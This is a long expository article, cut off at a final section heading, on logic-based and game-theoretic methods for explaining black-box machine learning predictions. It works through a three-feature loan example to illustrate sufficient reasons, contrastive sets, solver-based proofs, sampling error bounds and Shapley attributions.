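# Mathematical and Logical Methods for Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions, and Their Use in Science and Law

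## What a black-box prediction is and what it means to explain one

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. The model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns an output, such as a number, a category, or a yes or no. A model is a black box when a person can see its output but cannot work out what led to it. Explainable AI tries to account for such outputs. Part of the field uses logic, probability and game theory, and aims to explain a prediction with statements that other people can check.

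### The model as a function

A model that sorts cases into classes is a function that assigns each possible combination of feature values to exactly one class, however the model works internally. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, illustrates this with a model that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. There are eight possible combinations of test results, each with a fixed answer. A small decision graph with no probabilities in it gives the same eight answers, so the two are equivalent for the purpose of explaining decisions. Numerical features can be handled similarly, even when they have infinitely many possible values. A decision tree that only checks which of three age bands and which of four body mass index bands a patient falls in treats all possible patients as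 12 types.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and functions their owners keep secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and its documentation suggests to Rudin that people could interpret it if the company published it. Disclosure would not make a deep neural network comprehensible, because the network is too complicated to understand even when all its weights are public. A commercial neural network can easily be both secret and too complicated.

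### A credit decision small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's model receives three yes-or-no facts about an applicant, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether income is sufficient (I), whether the record is free of past defaults (N), and whether there is a guarantor (G). The model approves a loan if the applicant has no past defaults and has either sufficient income or a guarantor. In symbols, this rule is N ∧ (I ∨ G), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The applicant has insufficient income, a past default and no guarantor, so I=0, N=0 and G=0, and the model refuses the loan.

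| Sufficient income (I) | No past default (N) | Guarantor (G) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse (the applicant) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |

A real applicant would see only one row of this table and would not see the rule. The rule appears here only so that readers can check by hand what each explanation method returns. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) writes out a three-feature classifier in the same way and notes that a full listing may be infeasible for larger models. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows, so thirty such features give more than a billion rows.

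### Full access and query access

What someone can establish about a model depends on their access to it. Someone with full access has the model itself and can prove statements about all its inputs, while someone with query access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Auditors often call query access "black-box access", which is a little confusing because a neural network can still be a black box to an engineer who has full access to it.

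Outsiders can usually only query a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes querying through an external interface, with no view of the weights or intermediate computations, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the standard example of an investigator with this level of access is a regulator who arrives after an incident and can learn more only if the model's holder cooperates. A company that runs someone else's model has intermediate access. It may have logs and configuration files, which help to reconstruct an event, but without the weights it can prove no more about the function than the regulator can. The paper's taxonomy includes training data in the fullest level of access. Training data isn't needed to prove what a model does, but it is probably needed to find out how the model came to behave that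 way.

The distinction disappears in the credit example because eight queries reveal the whole table, but it returns quickly as the number of features grows. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that if nothing is known about the model's structure, even checking that certain facts always determine the output can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features those facts leave unspecified.

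### Four questions an explanation may answer

The refused applicant might want to know which facts were enough for the refusal. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that fixes the output, whatever the other features are. The applicant might instead ask how much each fact counted. An attribution gives each feature a number for this. Attributions are often computed with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The applicant might also ask what would have changed the result, or whether the result was right.

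Even in a table of eight rows, the questions "what was enough for this decision?" and "what would have to change to reverse it?" can have different answers. The past default was enough for the refusal, because all four rows with N=0 end in refusal. But removing the default from the record would not have got this applicant the loan, because the row with N=1 and the other two facts at 0 is also a refusal. Someone who asked what to change and was told only what was enough would be misled, even though the answer was true.

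With a chosen reference population (the set of cases to compare against), the table shows how the model reached its decision: which facts were enough to produce it, how much they counted and what would have reversed it. The table doesn't show whether the refusal was right. That depends on facts and judgments outside the model, such as whether the applicant would have repaid, whether the record of default is accurate and whether an old default should count at all. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) state in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a model can have a full and valid explanation and still be entirely wrong about reality.

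Answers about the model can still provide evidence about the world. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's anatomy. An explanation that identified the word would correctly describe the model, but one has to know something about hospitals to see that the word makes the model untrustworthy in a hospital with different equipment.

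### What formal rigour adds

The lender might tell the applicant, "We refused you because your income is insufficient." This doesn't explain the decision, because the applicant would have been refused at any income, and another applicant with the same low income but a clean record and a guarantor gets the loan. The statement does reflect a real trend, since three of the four rows with insufficient income end in refusal, compared with two of the four with sufficient income. Rudin suggests calling such statements "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

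In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) give the example of two friends who apply for loans at the same bank. Clive is told that the bank declined his loan because of his age range and income range, and Bessie is told that it approved hers for exactly the same reasons. Popular explanation tools do produce such contradictions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that the frequency reached 99.7% for some datasets and models, though this is a maximum and may be far from the typical rate. Even one contradiction shows that the stated facts did not determine the outcome.

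A formal explanation replaces the plausible sentence with a precise one, backs it with a proof or an error bound, and states its assumptions. For the applicant, the explanation is "if N=0, the model refuses, whatever I and G are." The proof is the four rows of the table where N=0. It assumes that each feature takes only the values listed and that the lender really runs this model. For larger models, researchers with full access translate the model into logical constraints and use an automated reasoner to search for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches the applicant on the stated facts but receives a different output. If the reasoner proves that none exists, the statement holds for every possible input.

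Query access usually yields an error bound. Blanc and colleagues define it as follows. Take a case x and a set C of its features, and draw a random case y that agrees with x on C. The set C explains the output f(x) with error ε if

Pr[ f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C ] ≤ ε.

If all eight rows are equally likely, "insufficient income" explains the refusal with error 1/4, and "past default" explains it with error 0. The error of 1/4 depends on the reference population. If few low-income applicants have both a clean record and a guarantor, this error shrinks, even though the model has not changed.

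Such a bound can require only a few hundred queries. Suppose someone submits 300 random cases that share the stated facts, and all get the same output. If the true error were above 1%, the chance of that would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation is the same for ten features or ten thousand. It cannot rule out rare exceptions, and the person asking for an explanation may be one. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm has a similar limit. It is guaranteed to succeed on most cases drawn uniformly from all combinations of yes-or-no features, but not on any particular case.

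A program that is supposed to find proofs may contain mistakes, so Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, asks for certified results as well as rigorous definitions and rigorous computation. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, acknowledges work that found bugs in publicly available logic-based explainers. An explanation can also be true but useless. "The model refused you because its rule assigns your case to refusal" is true of every refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) therefore also requires an informative explanation to narrow down how the model could behave, beyond what the prediction already shows.

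### From heuristic tools to logical definitions

Research on explanation in AI goes back to the 1970s, but the tools in wide use today are much newer. LIME (2016) approximates the complex model with a simple linear one around the case in question. SHAP (2017) computes attributions from Shapley values. Anchors (2018) looks for a small set of facts that almost always fixes the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the results of Anchors as heuristic approximations of sufficient reasons. None of these tools needs access to the model's internals, which partly explains their popularity.

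In mid-2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche defined a logical explanation for classifiers with two classes as a minimal set of facts sufficient for the prediction. In early 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva independently proposed an equivalent definition for classifiers in general, aiming to compute explanations with existing automated reasoners. For decision trees, finding one sufficient reason takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and solvers now handle fairly complex ensembles of trees. For neural networks, however, Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since the first experiments of 2019, at least where the proof has to cover all inputs. Researchers have turned instead to guarantees that hold within a set distance of the case being explained.

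### Why not use a readable model?

If nobody can read a model, one option is to replace it with a model people can read. Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions, partly on grounds of accuracy. Where the data form a table of meaningful features, she finds that simple models often do about as well as neural networks or large ensembles of trees. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains.

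Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. It can also make the same predictions using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

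This argument is strong against imitations but much weaker against proofs. The statement that a past default is enough to determine the credit decision is exactly true of the model because it covers only four of the eight rows.

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) offer another answer to Rudin, arguing that readable models need explaining too. Someone reading a decision tree will tend to give the whole path to a decision as the reason for it. If the lender's rule were a tree that checked income first and the default record next, the applicant's path would list insufficient income and a past default, though the default alone was enough. Izza (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that for some functions the number of unnecessary facts can grow without limit. In the 2023 experiments, the share of facts that could be removed while keeping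 the reason correct averaged about 60% on the worst dataset for trees from one commercial tool, and about 50% for rule lists. Finding what would change a prediction is harder still. For rule lists, even deciding whether it can change to another class is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on every instance.

Marques-Silva's 2026 overview calls the proposal to use readable models "largely discredited", which seems too strong. A reason with unnecessary conditions is still correct, and those conditions have no bearing on Rudin's accuracy comparisons or her complaint about secrecy. The results do undermine the assumption that anyone who can read a model can also pick out the shortest reason in it. They also give an argument for readable models, since the checks in the 2023 experiments took a small fraction of a second per case.

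A more damaging objection, where it applies, is that no adequate readable model exists. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes this view of many real-world problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a full black box. She grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but thinks some readability can be built into such models without losing accuracy. The type of model also doesn't settle whether people can read it. Merry and colleagues argue that a large regression may not be explainable, while a sparse neural network could be. Credit scoring is close to the best case for Rudin because it uses tables of meaningful features. She suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever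 an equally accurate readable model exists, and names credit scoring among the uses it might cover.

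## Proving which facts were enough to fix a decision

Even people who can read a model's rule tend to give more reasons than a decision needed. Finding the facts that were enough takes an exact definition and then a search. Write f for the model and v for the case to explain. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if

for every possible case x: if x and v agree on all features in X, then f(x) = f(v).

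The set of all features always passes this test, because only v itself agrees with v on everything. A sufficient reason is a set that passes the test but fails it as soon as any one feature drops out. A contrastive set is a set Y of features such that

for some possible case x: x and v agree on all features outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v),

and again Y must need every one of its features. A contrastive set only names features, whereas a counterfactual also gives them new values.

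The refused applicant has I=0, N=0 and G=0, and the lender's rule is N ∧ (I ∨ G). The refusal has two sufficient reasons. {N} is sufficient because the model refuses everyone with a past default, and {I, G} is sufficient because it refuses everyone who has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor. The second reason is longer but still qualifies because both of its features are needed. For example, an applicant with low income, a clean record and a guarantor gets the loan. The contrastive sets are {N, I} and {N, G}, because a clean record would have reversed the refusal only together with sufficient income or a guarantor.

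A sufficient reason comes from one case but holds for everyone who shares the facts it lists. If the bank had given Clive and Bessie sufficient reasons, it could not have cited the same facts to refuse one and approve the other.

### How each family of sets determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would make it miss a set. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. In the credit example, the minimal hitting sets of {N, I} and {N, G} are {N} and {I, G}. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

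For the proof, suppose X is sufficient but shares nothing with some contrastive set Y. Then one could get a different decision by changing only features in Y, which leaves X fixed and so contradicts its sufficiency. Now suppose X is not sufficient. Then some case agrees with v on X but gets a different decision. The features on which that case differs from v lie outside X and contain a contrastive set, so X shares nothing with that set. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set. The other half of the claim follows in the same way.

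The duality helps a program list all the sets, because each set it finds rules out part of the search. Suppose it has found {N}. Any other sufficient reason must leave out N, so the program tests the largest set without N, which is {I, G}, and finds that it is sufficient and that neither fact can be dropped. The next candidate must leave out N and at least one of I and G. If only I keeps its value, an applicant with a clean record and a guarantor gets the loan, so {N, G} is a contrastive set. Letting only G keep its value shows that {N, I} is another. Every sufficient reason must share a fact with each of these contrastive sets, so it must contain either N or both I and G. The program has already found both of those reasons, which proves that both lists are complete.

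In a decision tree, each path to a different decision requires a certain group of features to change, and the minimal groups are the contrastive sets. A program can find all of these sets in polynomial time and then compute the sufficient reasons as their hitting sets, although there may be a great many sufficient reasons.

Researchers call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no sufficient reason, which means it appears in no contrastive set either. To show that an applicant's postcode had no bearing on a refusal, a lender would have to prove that the postcode was irrelevant in this sense. This can be harder than finding one sufficient reason, because the proof must cover all of them. For random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), Marques-Silva reports that a method built for this problem was orders of magnitude faster than translating the problem directly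 for a general-purpose solver.

### The deletion algorithm

An algorithm can find a single sufficient reason by starting with every feature fixed at the applicant's value and then testing the features one at a time. For each feature, it lets that feature take any value and uses a solver to check whether any case that matches the remaining fixed features gets a different decision. If the solver proves that there is no such case, the feature stays free. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

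| Step | Still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free I | N=0, G=0 | No | I stays free |
| Free N | G=0 | Yes, with I=1 and N=1 | Fix N again |
| Free G | N=0 | No | G stays free |

The algorithm returns {N}. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make the decision easier to change, so a feature that had to be put back will still be necessary at the end. The algorithm queries the solver once per feature.

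The reason the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the facts. If the pass starts with N, the solver finds that low income and the lack of a guarantor ensure the refusal, so N stays free and the algorithm returns {I, G}. The applicant would hear "you had a past default" after one order and "you had neither sufficient income nor a guarantor" after the other. Both statements are proved, and a lender that runs the algorithm only once is in effect choosing between them. For larger inputs, the order also affects the length of the reason. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compared four orders on a small network that recognises traffic signs. Three produced reasons averaging about 355 features, and the fourth produced reasons averaging 737.

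### Turning a model into constraints

The solver checks whether three constraints can hold together: the fixed features have the applicant's values, the output is the one the model gives for the features, and the output differs from the applicant's. If no case satisfies all three, the decision cannot change while those features stay fixed. A SAT solver does this for variables that are true or false. At the last step in the table above, the constraints simplify to N = 0 and N ∧ (I ∨ G), which contradict each other. An SMT solver also handles numbers and arithmetic.

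Much of the necessary software already existed. Researchers can encode each fact about the applicant as a constraint that the solver may drop, and the model and the demand for a different output as constraints that it must keep. The sufficient reasons are then the minimal sets of facts that contradict the constraints it must keep, and the contrastive sets are the minimal sets of facts whose removal resolves the contradiction. Marques-Silva points out that algorithms for finding and listing both kinds of set were well known, and that researchers could apply them directly to explanations.

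A decision tree can be written as one "if ... then" statement per path. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives a tree that outputs −2 for people under 25 and 3 for those from 25 up to 30. From 30 on, it outputs −1 if income is at least 50,000 and 1 if it is lower. A boosted-tree model adds a constant to the outputs of many such trees, and the sign of the total decides the class. If this tree were the whole model, a 27-year-old would be in the positive class at any income, so age alone would be a sufficient reason. A 40-year-old with an income of 40,000 would also be in the positive class, but the reason would need both facts, because a higher income or an age under 25 could make the output negative. With hundreds of trees, the solver also has to work out which combinations of paths a single person can follow, which is much harder.

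Many neural networks consist of units, called ReLUs, that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum or zero, whichever is larger. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) encodes each unit of a small network for a solver as a linear equation and a choice between two cases. But each unit that could fall into either case doubles the number of combinations, so for larger networks researchers use specialised programs, called verifiers, that try to settle the question with bounds.

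*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first varies, one unit in the middle of the network, which computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives a score of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Even the lowest score in class 2's range is above the highest in class 1's, so the second and third inputs are sufficient to fix the prediction.

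An overlap between the two ranges would have proved nothing, because ranges computed unit by unit can include combinations that no actual input produces. When ranges overlap, a verifier picks a ReLU, treats its two cases separately and computes tighter ranges for each. Repeated splitting can produce exponentially many cases, so in practice users set a time limit, and the verifier can return "proved", "disproved" or "undecided".

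Bassan and colleagues also save time by merging units that behave alike. This produces a smaller network whose output ranges contain the outputs of the original, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse does not hold, so when a proof fails they enlarge the smaller network and try again.

### Easy and hard models

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time on every instance. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews what other researchers have proved about each kind of model. The difficulty of finding a reason depends a good deal on whether it must only contain nothing superfluous or must have the fewest features possible.

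| Model | One sufficient reason | Sufficient reason with the fewest features | Contrastive set with the fewest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Ensemble of trees | Hard | NP-hard or harder | NP-hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Harder than NP-hard problems in general | NP-hard |

For neural networks, finding the shortest reason would probably remain hard even with a solver that could instantly tell whether a given set of facts was enough. There are exponentially many sets to choose from, and checking each one requires proving a statement about all inputs. Reasons are much easier to find for some simpler models. For naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent evidence, a program can list the sufficient reasons with only polynomial time between one and the next.

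These are worst-case results, and practical cases are often easier, as solvers' results on tree ensembles show. For neural networks, most recent proofs cover only bounded changes, where a "free" feature may vary only within a set distance of its original value.

### How far proofs reach for neural networks

De Palma and colleagues present an algorithm called FAVEX and test it on networks with up to about 230,000 ReLUs. In one set of experiments, the inputs are 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and each freed pixel's brightness can change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the largest network, the verifier proved that about 327 pixels could vary together within this limit without changing the recognised digit. It found counterexamples for 207 others and could not decide 249. Fixing the remaining 457 pixels is therefore enough to guarantee the output. The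 computation took an average of 74 minutes per image, measured on only three images.

| ReLUs in the network | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation (of 784) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.20 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the allowed change grows with the network. Still, a person learns very little from an explanation that contains more than half of the image about why the network classified it as a 4. De Palma and colleagues concede that such explanations are too coarse, and suggest looking instead at the disproved pixels, which in their main example show a recognisable change from one digit to another.

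The standard version of the deletion algorithm returns undecided pixels to the fixed set. On the largest network, this version took four hours per image and found no counterexamples. FAVEX lets undecided pixels keep varying, which makes counterexamples easier to find, but a pixel may then count as disproved only because undecided pixels were varying too. In a nine-feature example that De Palma and colleagues base on breast cancer data, one feature is provably free if an undecided feature keeps its value, but disproved if the undecided feature may vary. A disproved pixel is therefore worth examining, but there may be a sufficient reason that doesn't include it.

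*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many pixels at once. Pixels that can each be freed safely alone may not be safe to free together. In the credit example, freeing either N or I alone cannot change the refusal, but freeing both can. FAME therefore computes a limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and frees a batch only if its limits add up to no more than the current class's guaranteed lead. It then recomputes the limits, which are now tighter, and tries to free more pixels.

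On a small network for traffic signs, FAME produced explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the earlier method VERIX+ took 185 seconds and produced explanations of 338. On another of the four test networks, FAME's explanations were longer, at 333 features against 313. The most ambitious test was on ResNet-2B, a compact network for colour photographs, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. With changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, a single round freed fewer than 6 of 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. Since its last stage can only free more pixels, the two averages probably cover different sets of images. Even with 476 pixels freed, more than half of the photograph remains in the explanation.

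### Models that make proofs easier

Another approach is to choose a type of model for which short proofs are easier to find. The lender's rule is equivalent to a points system that gives two points for a clean record, one for sufficient income and one for a guarantor, and approves applicants with at least three points. The refused applicant has none. Freeing I and G could add at most two points, which is not enough for approval, so {N} is a sufficient reason. It is also the shortest, because freeing N as well could bring the total to four. One can find it by freeing features in order of how many points they could add, starting with the fewest, and stopping before the total could reach three.

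A neural additive model works much the same way, except that a small neural network converts each feature into points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to bound how far each feature could move the total towards the opposite decision. It then sorts the features by these bounds and finds the cut-off by repeatedly halving the list. After sorting, the number of checks on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The method is guaranteed to find a reason with the fewest possible features.

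On a data set called CREDIT, the new method's reasons averaged 3.8 features and took 133 seconds each. The deletion algorithm returned 12.4 features in 474 seconds when it went through the features in their listed order, and 3.8 features in 408 seconds with a better order. On HELOC, a data set about home-equity loans, the new method's reasons were shorter but took longer. They had 5.6 features and took 318 seconds, while the deletion algorithm returned 15.6 features in 146 seconds with the listed order and 9.5 features in 250 seconds with the better one.

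All of these neural network results apply only to bounded changes. This is less of a problem for images, where a small bound rules out changes that would turn the picture into a different one. It matters more in lending, because a proof that covers income changes of up to 10% does not cover an applicant who earns twice as much.

The networks are also small. De Palma and colleagues took their largest one from previous work on training networks to withstand small changes, which makes them easier to verify than most. They note that networks with tens of millions of parameters are small compared with those in many real applications. They also expect that text, which comes in separate words rather than continuous values, may need substantially different techniques. Bassan and colleagues, in their work on additive models, acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Proofs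 of this kind are unlikely soon for the largest current systems.

### When outsiders can only submit queries

Someone without full access to the model has to rely on a sample of its behaviour, which can be misleading. In another experiment with additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each question to the verifier with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The resulting reasons were shorter than the proved ones and took 5 to 7 seconds each, but when a verifier checked them, only 31% were sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow peak in a model's output, and one such peak can be enough to change the decision.

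Létoffé and colleagues make a weaker claim by applying the definitions of sufficient reasons and contrastive sets to a sample instead of all possible cases. The sample may be the training data or a set of queries with the model's outputs. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient then only requires going through the sample's rows, which takes polynomial time however complex the model is. The result is certain, but only for the sample.

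Suppose an investigator has seen all eight rows of the credit table except the approved applicant with I=0, N=1 and G=1. Every low-income applicant in this sample is refused, so low income looks sufficient on its own. The sufficient reasons on the sample are {I} and {N}, and the only contrastive set is {I, N}. The guarantor no longer appears in any of these sets. A refused applicant who relied on this explanation would conclude that a guarantor could not help, although a guarantor and a clean record would have secured the loan.

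Anchors also works with queries, and its user chooses the probability with which a rule must keep the output the same. In an example from Rocha Filho and colleagues, a model classifies iris flowers, and the rule is that if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is greater than 1.5, the answer is "versicolor". Anchors estimates the probability from cases it generates, so the estimate depends on how it generates them. In the credit example, "insufficient income" has an error of 1/4 when all eight rows are equally likely, so it would pass with a threshold of 70% and fail with one of 95%.

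An auditor can bound how often such a rule fails by extending the earlier calculation for 300 queries to any number n. Let p be the violation rate, the share of cases that satisfy the rule but get a different output. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent draws that satisfy the rule is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the n draws show no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 draws.

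The auditor must choose the rule before making the draws. Anyone who tests 1,000 rules on the same draws and reports one that survived needs a bound of about 10/n instead, because with so many rules a bad one may well survive by luck.

The bound also holds only for the population sampled. Suppose that one in 1,000 low-income applicants has both a clean record and a guarantor. There is a 74% chance that 300 draws will include no one from this group. The auditor will then report, correctly, that the violation rate is below 1%, even though the rule "low income means refusal" is wrong for everyone in the group.

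### Reasons that are too long or too narrow

Even with full access to the model, a sufficient reason can be longer than it needs to be, because it has to hold for every combination of the other features, including impossible ones. If the only person who would get a different decision is a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, the solver still counts that person as a counterexample.

The remedy is to add known facts about the world to the solver's constraints. Suppose the lender accepts guarantors only for applicants with sufficient income. Then nobody can have I=0 and G=1, and {I} replaces {I, G} as a sufficient reason. The investigator with the incomplete sample reached the same conclusion. It was wrong in that case because the missing applicant could have existed, but it is right here as long as the lender makes no exceptions.

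Another remedy is to tolerate some exceptions. A probabilistic reason is a set of facts that fixes the decision with a probability of at least δ, given a reference population. Setting δ to 1 brings back the strict definition, except that cases with zero probability are ignored. Tolerating exceptions usually makes reasons shorter, but adding a fact can now make a set worse, and the deletion algorithm relied on this never happening. Suppose the lender also refuses an applicant with sufficient income, a past default and no guarantor. If all eight rows are equally likely, the probability of a refusal is 5/8 with nothing fixed, and fixing the sufficient income lowers it to 1/2. A feature that was necessary at one step may therefore turn out to be superfluous later, so a single pass is no longer enough. Bassan and colleagues report in their complexity review that finding a probabilistic reason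 with nothing superfluous is NP-hard even for decision trees.

They also prove that a suitable set of features can be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks, if the guarantee only has to hold on average over the cases in a fixed data set. However, such a set describes the model in general, and the guarantee may fail for the particular applicant who asked.

Reasons can also be too narrow. "Height 180 cm and age 56" applies to hardly anyone, but "height between 175 and 185 cm and age between 50 and 60" covers many patients. Rocha Filho and colleagues start from a sufficient reason and use an optimiser to find how far each value can move in either direction before the prediction could change. Widening one feature's range first can leave less room to widen the others, so their better method limits the first expansions. In tests on 12 data sets, its explanations covered up to 72.6%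 more cases on average than those of the simpler version, but it took 55.65% more computing time.

Ranges still treat every feature separately. In a model of heart attack risk, the cholesterol level at which the prediction changes may depend on the patient's age. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows any formula that guarantees the prediction, including inequalities that combine several features. The method uses a solver to prove that the patient's values guarantee the prediction, then extracts a more general condition from the proof. For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, this took 0.04 seconds per patient, but the conditions contained 51 inequalities on average. Removing all superfluous inequalities reduced the average to about 4 but raised the time to 17 seconds. On two larger networks, the full reduction did not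 finish within the two-hour limit for each data set.

A reason that covers many cases may include some that the model decided the same way by only a narrow margin. In the points version of the lender's rule, {N} covers both the applicant with no points and someone with a past default, sufficient income and a guarantor, who is refused for being one point short of approval. Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary sufficient reasons for boosted trees often cover cases in which the model is much less confident than in the case being explained. They therefore let the user set a minimum confidence for every case the reason covers, and found that this made the reasons only slightly longer.

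## Measuring how much each fact counted

The refusal has two sufficient reasons, {N} and {I, G}, but these do not show how much the applicant's past default counted compared with the low income. Attributions are meant to show this, and the best-known ones use the rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's profit among its members.

### Dividing the gap between a prediction and the average

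Shapley's rule starts from a value function v, which says what each set S of members would earn on its own. Suppose the members join one at a time. Each member's share is the change in v when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For n members, the share of member i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

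SHAP treats the features as the members. It defines v(S) as the model's average output over a reference population when the features in S take the applicant's values. If S is empty, v(S) is the model's overall average, and if S contains every feature, it is the applicant's prediction. The Shapley values therefore divide the difference between the applicant's prediction and the overall average among the features.

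In the credit example, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose each feature is 1 for half the population, independently of the others. The average approval rate is then 3/8. Setting I=0 or G=0 alone lowers it to 1/4. Setting both to 0, or setting N=0, lowers it to 0. The table shows how much each feature changes the rate for each order in which the features are set.

| Order | N | I | G |
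|---|---|---|---|
| N, I, G | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| N, G, I | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| I, N, G | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| I, G, N | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| G, N, I | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| G, I, N | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |

The default accounts for more than half of the gap of −3/8, and the other two facts share the rest equally.

As *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) explains, Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties:

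- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two members who always contribute the same get the same share, like I and G here.
- Null player: a member who never changes v gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. For a model that adds up many trees, one can therefore work out the attributions tree by tree.

These properties determine a unique division only for a given value function v. Every value function has its own Shapley values, which satisfy all four properties, so the uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer SHAP's choice of v to another.

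In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, SHAP gives feature j an attribution of βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, xⱼ is its value and μⱼ is its average (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). Someone with an exactly average income therefore gets an attribution of 0 for income, even if the model gives income more weight than any other feature.

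Computing the formula directly takes a long time because every set S needs its own average. Fast exact methods exist for some types of model, but in most other cases the SHAP software approximates the result.

### How the reference population changes the scores

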